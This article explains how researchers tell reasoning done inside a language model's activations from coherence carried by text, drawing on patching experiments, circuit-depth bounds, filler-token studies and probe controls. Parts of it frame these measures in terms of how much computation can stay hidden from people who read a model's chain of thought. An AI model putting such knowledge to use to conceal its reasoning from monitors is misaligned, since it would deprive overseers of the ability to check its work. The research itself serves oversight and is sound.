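# Telling internal coordination from scaffolded coherence in language models by their activations

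## What is the difference between internal coordination and scaffolded coherence?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. The network computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a passage, software picks one and adds it to the passage, and the process repeats. This process produces essays whose endings fit their openings, proofs in which line twelve uses a value from line three, and one-word answers to questions that require two facts. *Coherence* means that the parts of an output fit each other and that the output fits the question.

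The parts of a model's output can fit together for different reasons. In *internal coordination*, several computations inside the network use the same result, which the network derived itself and which appears nowhere in the text. In *scaffolded coherence*, the network received the linking result, plan or format as text that a user put in the prompt, the model wrote earlier in its own reasoning, or a search tool returned. The outputs may match word for word, so reading them isn't enough to tell the two apart. Researchers therefore look at *activations*, the vectors of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. What they can hope to find depends on how information moves through the network.

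### From one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its *embedding*. The *residual stream* at each token's position is a vector that starts as the embedding, and every layer of the network reads from it and adds to it. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of several Claude models, the stream holds little more than the token's identity at the first layer, and the layers add the rest.

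Each layer makes two additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write them as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention part (Attn) fetches information from other positions. It computes three shorter vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at all positions so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mixture of values to the current stream. The feed-forward part (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) multiplies the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies it back. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive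 Monitoring and Control* (2025) spells out, attention reads from the preceding positions as well as its own, while an MLP operates only on the position where it sits. Attention mostly moves and combines information, and MLPs often transform it or retrieve stored facts.

Because both parts only add, the stream at any layer equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. An experimenter can therefore remove one addition, or replace it with the corresponding one from another run, and then run the remaining layers. The equations leave out a rescaling step, which complicates the sum a little.

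After the last layer $L$, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)).$$

LN is the rescaling step, the matrix $W_U$ produces one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one. *Failure by Interference* (2025) mentions these as the two usual choices.

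One such run of the layers over the text so far is called a *forward pass*. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the next pass on the longer text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) therefore treat a whole generated answer as a sequence of copies of one network, each taking as input the prompt and the tokens from all the copies before it.

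In practice, software stores the keys and values from earlier positions in a *cache*, so that attention at later positions can read them without recomputing them each time. The cache saves computation but adds no information, because a fresh run over the same text would give the same keys and values, apart from rounding differences.

### Three routes for an intermediate result

Suppose a network has computed by layer 20, at some position, that the animal in the text is a spider, and a later computation needs this result. The result can move up to layer 21 and above at the same position, because those layers read the stream that layer 20 adds to. It can also move across to later positions, where attention in layer 21 and above can read it through the cache. Or the model can output the token "spider", which software then feeds back in as the next input.

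Information that moves up through the layers or across token positions stays internal to the network, in the activations, and doesn't appear in the transcript. A written token leaves the network as text, which anyone with access can read, delete or replace before the next pass begins.

A written token can also carry information back to earlier layers, which the internal routes cannot do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say these routes, which they call opaque paths, go only "up" or "right" through the grid of layers and positions. A result that forms at layer 20 therefore comes too late for layer 10, at its own position and at every later one. If the model writes the result as a token, the result re-enters at the bottom, and all layers can work on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before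 its answer, as a form of working memory and the only way for information to flow from later layers to earlier ones. Without that memory, the longest sequence of steps a standard transformer can take is proportional to its number of layers, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

However, a sampled token carries little information back into the model's first layer. If the model gave "spider" a probability of 60% and "silkworm" 30%, the embedding of "spider" contains nothing about "silkworm". The activations behind that choice are still in the cache, and attention at later positions can still use them. Writing a result down therefore adds a route by which it can affect later text without removing the internal ones, which is a large part of why the sources of coherence are hard to separate.

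### Altering the text, altering the activations

Given a model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the text determines every activation. Every answer therefore comes from both the text and the activations, so asking which of the two it came from is not a definite question. It becomes definite once it specifies what one would change.

A *scaffold* is any structure that reaches a forward pass as text, whether in a prompt, earlier written reasoning, a tool's output or another model's message. Coherence is scaffolded to the extent that it disappears or changes when someone removes or alters the scaffold and reruns the model.

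An experimenter can also leave every token unchanged and overwrite part of an activation with its value from another run, then let the layers above finish the pass. This is called *activation patching*. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) gave a model each question with two different instructions, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the answer. They stored the activations of a few late layers at every token generated in the reasoning run. Then they substituted these, one at a time, for the activation in the same layer at the last position of the answer-only prompt. The model and the prompt stayed the same and the software always took the most probable token, so any change in the answer had to come from the patch.

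A successful patch does not establish internal coordination, though, because scaffolds work through activations too. If the word "spider" appears in the text, overwriting the activations at that word may well change what the model writes next about legs. Internal coordination also requires that the text does not contain the result and that more than one computation uses it.

Deleting a passage to test whether a model relies on it removes more than its content, because each extra token also gives the model another run through its layers. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which Pfau and colleagues (2024) replaced a meaningful chain of thought with dots and found that models could still solve complex tasks. Removing the dots would presumably hurt performance, even though they supply no intermediate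 result. It is therefore more informative to change a scaffold's content while keeping its length and place.

Patching needs a similar control, because overwriting any activations can disturb a network. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) uses one to test written reasoning. It takes a run with a chain of thought, overwrites the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without one, and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. It then does the same at an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. Only a larger fall at the reasoning tokens suggests that the answer depended on those positions in particular.

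### One question answered three ways

One example of a *two-hop question* is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Answering it properly means finding one fact (the animal is a spider) and using it to look up another (spiders have eight legs).

Suppose the model outputs "8" at once, and the word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the output. If the model used "spider", it was an *unspoken intermediate*, carried up the layers or across positions. Editing the text can't remove a word that isn't there, so the test has to patch the model's activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer from 8 to 6.

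Without such a test, a correct "8" doesn't show that the model represented a spider, because it may have learned a direct association between webs and the number eight. Pan and colleagues report that such shortcuts are common. In one study they cite, models represented the linking entity internally when they reasoned through it, but not when a question allowed a shortcut. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the shortcuts were removed. A model can therefore answer without a scaffold and without internally deriving an intermediate result.

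Now suppose the model first writes "The animal is a spider" and then gives the number. The pass that produces "8" has the word "spider" in its input. We can test whether the model relies on that word by replacing it with "ant" and letting the model continue. If it does, it should output 6, but if it still works from "spins webs" in the original question, it will output 8, and the sentence about the spider did not affect the answer. Even when the model relies on the written word, the hop from "spins webs" to "spider" took place inside the network, a few tokens earlier.

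In the remaining version, the model sends a query to a search tool outside the network, and the tool returns "spider". The model receives this result as tokens, like the rest of its input. *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese copy of OpenAI's guide to the prompt format for its gpt-oss models, shows how this works with code for a weather lookup. The tool's reply, a temperature of 20 and sunshine, is added to the conversation as a message, and the software converts the whole conversation into tokens for the model. When the reply is "spider", the model doesn't need to have worked out in any forward pass which animal spins webs, but the number of legs still has to come from its weights.

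All three versions end in "8". In the pass that outputs it, the self-written and the tool-supplied "spider" look much alike. They have the same embedding at the bottom layer, and different surrounding text marks who wrote the word. Telling them apart requires examining the earlier passes, where the model either did or did not work out the animal. The transcript may not keep the evidence either. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* instructs developers to keep the written reasoning in the input after a tool call and to drop it once the model has given a final answer. If that answer was just "8" and the user then asks about the animal, the model has to work out the spider again.

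Even if the model uses "spider" as an intermediate step in the direct answer, this is not coordination in the strict sense, because only the leg count depends on the animal. A more demanding prompt could ask the model to multiply the number of legs on the animal that spins webs by the number of letters in its name, which gives 8 × 6 = 48. If both factors draw on one internal result, replacing that result, "spider", with "ant" should give 6 × 3 = 18. If the swap gives 36 or 24, it has changed only one factor, so the two computations were not sharing what the experimenter altered. The example illustrates what sort of result would count as coordination, whether or not current models can do this calculation in a single pass.

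### Why the difference is one of degree

Every forward pass starts from text, so a text edit can alter any answer that depends on its question. In the direct version, for example, changing "spins webs" to "makes honey" should change the answer. It makes more sense to ask where each result came from, such as "spider" or "8", than to sort whole outputs into internal and scaffolded.

A prompt affects the output only through the network's processing. Even when the prompt contains a detailed plan, the model still has to work out which step comes next and what that step requires in the particular case. In the tool version of the spider question, the scaffold supplies one hop and the network supplies the other. Most real uses of language models probably also combine scaffolding with internal computation.

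Written reasoning also makes the distinction less clear, because activations at the reasoning tokens can contain information that the words do not. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patched single activations from generated chains on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, into other runs, and concluded that strong reasoning can persist in internal states that the written chain does not fully reflect. Mehrafarin and Konstas applied the same kind of patch to 25 tasks. On average, 17% of the stored activations led to the correct answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. These figures need careful interpretation, because the bare-answer prompt was right 46% and 52% of the time without a patch, so patching lowered accuracy on average, and a disturbed model will sometimes answer yes-or-no tasks correctly by luck. Arithmetic tasks provide better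 evidence, because a wrong number rarely changes to the right one by chance.

Some designs remove the distinction between internal coordination and scaffolded coherence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss proposals for *continuous latent chain of thought*, in which the model's final activation goes straight back in as the next input, with no token in between. A result could then return to the bottom layer without being written as text. Such a model would leave no text to edit for the editing test, and "internal" would no longer mean "up or across".

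### One pass or a whole response

Many studies examine a single token's forward pass. The text is fixed, and the experimenter asks which activations led to that one prediction. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing such computations explain one specific token, and they consider behaviour that unfolds over many generated tokens a continuing difficulty.

Other studies analyze the whole generated response, during which text is repeatedly fed back into the model. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that a single forward pass is too small a unit for studying models that take their own output as input, so they analyze sentences instead. They took 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 48-layer reasoning model. The average solution had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 4,200 forward passes. To measure how much a sentence mattered,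 they generated 100 continuations that included it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they kept only those in which a sentence with a different meaning took its place, then compared the final answers across the two sets. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt shifted the answers more than sentences that carried out a calculation.

What a finding can support depends on whether the experiment tested the whole response or a single pass. If changing a planning sentence changes the answer, the response as a whole relied on that sentence as a scaffold, but the experiment doesn't show what any one of the 4,200 passes computed. If a patch reveals an intermediate result in one pass that the model never wrote out, we still don't know whether the surrounding argument held together because of such intermediates or because the model kept rereading its own plan.

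Bogdan and colleagues also tried both kinds of change on the same responses. Besides resampling sentences, they kept the text fixed, blocked all later attention to one sentence at a time, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The two measures of how sentences affect one another were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 responses, but weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, given that resampling is noisy and picks up indirect effects as well as direct ones, while blocking attention isolates direct effects. Blocking attention may also push a model into states that don't occur in normal use, which would lower the agreement further. With correlations this low, ranking sentences by the effect of resampling them is a poor substitute for ranking them by the effect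 of blocking attention to them.

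## How much can a model work out without writing anything down?

When a model has to answer immediately, its number of layers limits how long a chain of reasoning it can complete. If a task needs a longer chain, the model must have used written text to reach a correct answer. This conclusion doesn't require measuring activations, but it depends on conditions that are hard to establish for any real question.

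### Why the number of layers sets a limit

A transformer with $L$ layers processing a text of $T$ tokens does $T \times L$ pieces of work in one forward pass, one for each layer at each position. A result that forms in one layer is available only to the layers above it, so most of these pieces cannot build on one another.

Now take a chain of results $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$ in which each depends on the one before, and let $\ell_i$ be the layer where $r_i$ forms. Then

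$$\ell_1 < \ell_2 < \dots < \ell_n \le L, \qquad \text{so} \quad n \le L.$$

This bound doesn't depend on the length of the text. A longer text lets the model run more chains in parallel, but not longer ones. The count is approximate because attention and the MLP run in sequence within a layer, and each may complete a step.

Each written token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, which allows up to $L$ further steps. After $k$ written tokens, the longest possible chain has about $(k+1)L$ steps. The 48-layer model that Bogdan and colleagues studied could complete roughly 48 steps in a chain before its first token. By the end of an average solution of 4,208 tokens, the limit was about 200,000.

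The same reasoning applies to two-hop questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", an example from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024). If the network retrieves "John Lennon" in layer 20 but stores the fact about his wife in layer 10, the first result comes too late for the second lookup. A model can therefore have plenty of layers for two lookups and still be unable to do these two in sequence. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts needed for a question would be in the right order about half the time.

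### What the theorems say

The limit applies to the sequential steps a task requires, which may be far fewer than a person would take. Adding 64 numbers one after another takes 63 sequential additions, but adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, takes six rounds of parallel additions. To show that written text was necessary, one has to know that no method with few enough sequential steps exists.

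Complexity theory measures this by circuit depth. A *circuit* breaks a computation into simple operations called gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a neural network as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without the size limit, an enormous lookup table could replace any computation. Nobody can find the smallest depth in practice, but any such circuit gives an upper bound.

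Their gates take at most two inputs, so summing $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ levels. Each layer sums over the width $D$ of the activations and, in attention, over the $T$ tokens. A whole pass therefore has depth $O(L(\log T + \log D))$. On this stricter count, depth grows with the length of the text, but only logarithmically.

Theorems about transformers without a chain of thought concern a model of fixed depth given longer and longer inputs. According to Balesni and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that such models can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can count how many of their inputs are on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that results of this kind bound the depth either by a constant or by $O(\log n)$ for inputs of length $n$, depending on the assumptions.

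Pan and colleagues name two problems as out of reach: parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) and graph connectivity (whether a path joins two points). Parity is a poor example because constant-depth circuits can solve it if their gates can count. Connectivity is a better example, though its exclusion from TC⁰ depends on a conjecture that most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The same is true of a type of planning problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention.

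A model that writes out a chain of thought can in principle get past this limit. It can evaluate a circuit of any depth by working gate by gate and writing each gate's output as a token, so each pass only has to find two earlier tokens and combine them. This assumes that the model has suitable weights and can write enough tokens, and it leaves open whether training produces such weights.

None of these theorems gives a number for a particular model, and Balesni and colleagues doubt how much they constrain models with more than a hundred layers.

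### Putting numbers on the limit

*Opaque serial depth* is the greatest circuit depth between one readable point in a computation and the next. If tokens count as readable and activations do not, this is the depth of a single forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts.

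Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, use slightly different gates in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Their approximation for a standard transformer is

$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17),$$

with $d$ the width of the residual stream and $S$ the length of the text. For 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$. Doubling the text adds 60, and doubling the layers doubles the total. Most of these operations go into adding up long sums, so a depth of 5,160 is nowhere near 5,160 steps of reasoning. The measure is more useful for comparing designs than for deciding whether a given question was too hard for one pass.

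By this measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown slowly over recent years. Some designs would change that:

- A *looped* transformer runs the same layers $k$ times before each token, which multiplies the depth by $k$.
- If layers at different heights share one cache, early layers can read what late layers computed at earlier positions. The depth then grows in proportion to the length of the text.
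- If a model stores activations and reads them back in later sessions, no bound in terms of layers and text length holds at all.

Arguing from the limit therefore requires knowing the architecture, which developers of the leading models rarely publish. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computation graph of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* points out that the models in between may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

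The Redwood definition also restricts which tokens count as text. The tokens must have gotten their meaning from training on material people can understand, developers must not have added new ones for private use, and no later training may have turned them into a code for activations. The definition allows ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the resulting chain of thought becomes illegible. So when a task exceeds the limit, some results must have passed through tokens, but a reader may not be able to find those results in the words.

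### How far models get when they must answer at once

In tests of direct answering, models usually fail well before they reach any theoretical limit. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions by nesting one fact inside another, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model had to reply with only the answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 17% and 5%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance, even with the prompting aids described below.

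To guard against memorised shortcuts and lucky guesses, Greenblatt combined largely unrelated facts. He chose question forms with so many possible answers that always giving the most likely one would be right less than 5% of the time. He also avoided phrases like "17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. Missing knowledge was not the obstacle, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the nested ones when it could reason in writing.

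The Gemini figures are less reliable than the others because Google offers no way to switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply himself and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the results. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4 reached only 9.7% on two-hop questions with the best of several prompts, so current models probably do better than the ones he tested.

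Another of his experiments is evidence that the depth limit doesn't explain the failure at four hops. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables in the prompt that listed the possible answers for each hop, so that it could find every fact in the text. When he repeated the problem and tables, the model answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. It evidently has enough layers for four dependent lookups, but it can't reliably chain facts that it has to retrieve from its weights.

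*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* provides similar evidence. Its test set, SOCRATES, leaves out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the two facts needed for an answer 80% of the time when the unstated intermediate answer was a country, but 5% of the time when it was a year. Both kinds of question take two steps, so the number of layers cannot explain the gap.

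An extra dependent step seems to reduce accuracy more than extra parallel work does. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When he asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, their accuracy fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The two sets of questions drew on slightly different facts, but that difference is hardly enough to explain such a large drop.

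Researchers can better control what a model has memorized by using invented facts. Balesni and colleagues trained four models, among them Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always placing the two in separate documents. For 450 of the 693 pairs, they also included the combined question in the training data to teach the models how to combine facts. They kept the combined questions for the other 243 as a test. The models recalled the single facts and could combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born.

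The order in which the facts were stored did not fully explain the failure. In one experiment, the researchers trained the first facts only into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts only into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy on the combined questions stayed at chance.

The result changed when only one of the facts was invented. The researchers taught the same model, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 63 kinds of question, it answered about 20% correctly without writing anything first. It knew only about 65% of the real facts involved, so it could not have scored higher than that. No document could have contained the combined answer, so these successes are good evidence that models can do two hops within their activations. Finding out how a model does so in a given case requires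 intervening on those activations.

Balesni and colleagues speculate that a model learns "Hay" as an output when it learns about Russ and as an input when it learns about Hay's birthplace, and that its internal representations for these roles may not match. If so, writing the name down helps because it turns an output into an input, not because the model lacks depth. A model may then need a scaffold even for a question that takes far fewer steps than its depth allows.

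### Filler tokens

Suppose a prompt puts a hundred dots between the question and the answer. The dots give the model a hundred more positions to compute in, but they carry no result back to the bottom layer, because they are the same whatever the model has computed. In the derivation above, filler increases $T$ but does not change $L$.

Early models did not benefit from filler. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 performed the same with and without it, though their own small transformers could learn to use it with special training. More recent models use filler without such training. When Greenblatt inserted the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Repeating the problem several times worked about as well.

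In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found similar gains in two large open models, whose activations they could inspect. The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
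| Solve a chain of equations in the prompt | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet were about equally helpful as filler, while scrambled sequences were less effective. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses filler to work on a question it has already read. The effect isn't universal, since Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

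Brauer and colleagues examined the filler positions with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final conversion into token probabilities to the residual stream at an earlier layer. In the equation task, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order by layer depth as they did at the answer position alone when there was no filler. When the model wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler thus seems to spread an ordinary forward pass over more positions, as the depth argument predicts.

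They also tested whether the answer depends on what the filler positions hold. They took pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, and copied the cached keys and values at those positions from one run into the other. The answer changed in 34.7% of cases. The model gave the other problem's answer in only 6.4%, so most changes were other errors. But the copying raised that answer from rank 236 to rank 15 among the candidate tokens, which random damage would be unlikely to do.

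Filler cannot lengthen the chain of sequential computation, so any question that a model answers with filler but not without it was already within the depth limit. If a model fails to answer immediately, that is therefore weak evidence that the question needs written steps, since the model may only have lacked positions to work in. A fairer test would compare written reasoning with the same amount of filler. Testing whether a model relied on a particular chain of reasoning that it wrote requires separate experiments on that chain.

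### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Models with a continuous latent chain of thought avoid the limit because they feed activations back in directly. If nobody can read the vectors it passes along, a model that takes 1,000 such steps has 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of one pass. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall, Chughtai and colleagues (2026) show how much the estimate depends on whether the vectors are readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a whole stretch of text repeatedly and carries continuous vectors from one revision to the next. Its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if those vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

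A design that permits long chains need not produce them. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI, a method that trains one model in two modes. In the first, the model writes out its steps. In the second, it produces a fixed number of vectors, here six, and then the answer, while training pushes its activations just before the answer towards those from the written mode. Their model had three layers. Its task was to start from a number $s_1 = x_1$ and repeatedly compute

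$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50},$$

where (mod 50) means keeping the remainder after division by 50.

With two steps, the model worked roughly as hoped. The logit lens found the intermediate value $s_2$ at all six vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. The last input, $x_3$, went directly to the answer position, where the model combined it with $s_2$. Liang and Pan then changed $x_2$, which makes $s_2$ wrong, and restored activations from the original run one position at a time. Restoring them at the marker that opens the vector sequence brought accuracy back to as much as 100%, and at the first vector to about 80%. Restoring them at the third vector or any later one had no effect, although $s_2$ was still readable there. The earlier vectors, which still held the wrong value, may have outweighed the one correct copy.

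In three-step problems, both intermediate values could be read from the vectors. With four or more steps, only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, could be read.

Liang and Pan's explanation is that the modulus, 50, is not prime, so a step can destroy information. If $x_t$ is 10, for example, the result can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, and most of what came before no longer matters. A model can then do fairly well by tracking only the last few steps. When the modulus is prime, every step except multiplication by zero keeps different earlier values different, so the model needs the whole history. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped, and the intermediate values became hard to read or disappeared. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the researchers could set how many steps lose information. The feedback loop allowed a longer chain of computation than the model's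 three layers do, but the model had not learned to use it on the problems that needed it most.

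## What does it show when a probe can read something from activations?

Liang and Pan could still read an intermediate value from their model's later vectors, although restoring those vectors had no effect on the answer. Finding a result in a network's activations therefore does not show that the network relies on it. Much of the evidence about what language models represent internally comes from *probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. A probe can score well for several reasons, many of which have nothing to do with internal coordination.

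### How researchers train and score a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations indicate that the animal described in a prompt is a spider. We run the model on many prompts and store the activation $h$ at one chosen layer and token position. We label each prompt $y = 1$ if the animal is a spider and $y = 0$ if it isn't. A linear probe turns each activation into a probability,

$$\hat p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

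where $w$ is a vector as long as $h$ and $b$ is a single number. The product $w^\top h$ measures how far the activation extends in the direction $w$. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only $w$ and $b$, to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log \hat p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\hat p(h_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual examples. Memorisation is a risk because an activation often has thousands of entries, while a study may have only a few hundred labelled examples. Researchers then score the probe on examples they kept out of training.

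Accuracy is a poor score when one label is rare. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, study an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each moment whether to speak. Only about 13% of the moments in their data call for speaking, so a probe that always outputs "stay silent" would be right 87% of the time. They use *AUROC* instead (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

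$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-).$$

A probe that always gives the same output gets 0.5, however rare the positive label is, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

Researchers usually train a separate probe for every layer they examine. If they pick the best layer by its score on the test examples, luck inflates the result, so Mendi and Bent chose the layer using only the training examples.

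### Decodable, computed, used

If a probe scores well on held-out examples, the property it reads is *decodable*, meaning that a simple formula can recover it from the activations. The claim that the model *computed* the property is stronger, because it means that the model's layers derived something the text did not state. The claim that the model *uses* the property is stronger still, because it means that changing the property inside the network would change what the model does next.

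A property can be decodable without any computation by the model. If the word "spider" is in the prompt, its embedding already identifies the animal at the bottom layer. The probe can also do the last step itself. Suppose a model has recalled two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and holds them along two directions $u$ and $v$, so that $u^\top h = x$ and $v^\top h = y$. Then

$$(u+v)^\top h = x + y,$$

and a linear probe that predicts numbers can read off the sum even if no layer ever added the two. It could not get the product $xy$ from those two directions alone, but a probe with a nonlinear layer could. This is one reason to prefer linear probes when the question is what the model computed.

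A model can also compute something that no later part of the model uses. A probe's score can't rule this out, because training and scoring a probe don't change what the model computes.

### What the controls exclude

Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to find out how much of a probe's score comes from its ability to memorise. They gave each word a random label and used the same label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label of each word. If it does nearly as well on them as on the real property, its score on the real property is not informative.

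A simpler version shuffles the labels among the examples, which should bring the score down to chance. This is worth doing even when the chance level seems obvious, because the shuffled score can stay above it. One of Mendi and Bent's probes sorted examples into five categories, where guessing gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each category) of 0.20. With shuffled labels it reached about 0.29, so a score of 0.30 on the real labels would have shown almost nothing.

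Another control runs the same text through a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry scrambled information about the input tokens, which a probe can learn to use. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found that probes on an untrained network scored above chance but below probes on trained networks. Only the part of a probe's score above the untrained baseline depends on what the model learned in training.

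Neither control detects a flaw in how researchers collected the examples. Many of Mendi and Bent's positive examples came from one kind of source and many of their negative ones from another, so a probe could have separated the two kinds of conversation without detecting the decision. When they tested within one kind at a time, they lost most of the apparent signal from before the reasoning. Testing on topics or formats absent from training also checks for this kind of flaw. A probe they trained on three-line conversations performed near chance on full-length ones.

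The most important control for separating internal from scaffolded structure is the *text baseline*, the score of a predictor that sees only the text. Mendi and Bent use a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give more weight to words that are rare in other texts. If this regression predicts as well as the probe, the words alone were enough, and the probe's success is no evidence that the model derived anything.

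However, the strength of a text baseline depends on its predictor. The text and the weights together determine every activation, so a powerful enough predictor could match any probe, in the extreme case by running the model itself. If a probe beats word counts, the activations contain information that word counts lack, but it may still be information that a careful reader would get from the same text.

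### A probe that scores 90% and adds nothing

Suppose 1,000 prompts each describe an animal without naming it, 500 of them a spider and 500 an ant. The word "web" occurs in 450 of the spider prompts and 50 of the ant prompts. A text baseline that outputs "spider" if the prompt contains "web" and "ant" otherwise classifies 450 prompts of each kind correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. Its AUROC is $0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$.

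Now suppose a probe on the activations also reaches 90%, while shuffled labels give 50%. These results don't show that the model has identified which animal each prompt describes, because the probe could get the same score by detecting the word "web". If it outputs "spider" for exactly the 500 prompts containing "web", it makes the same 100 mistakes as the baseline, and its output adds no information beyond whether the word is present.

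A probe can have the same score as the text baseline and still add information. For example, a different probe might be right on 60 of the 100 prompts where the word misleads and on 840 of the other 900, with its mistakes split evenly between the two animals. It would also score 90%. Among the 500 prompts with "web", it would output "ant" 60 times and be right 30 times. The animal is therefore an ant in half of those 60 prompts, compared with 10% of all prompts with "web". The test is whether predictions improve when we give the probe's output to the text baseline. Comparing the two total scores can wrongly suggest that the probe adds information or that it doesn't.

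### When a decision becomes readable

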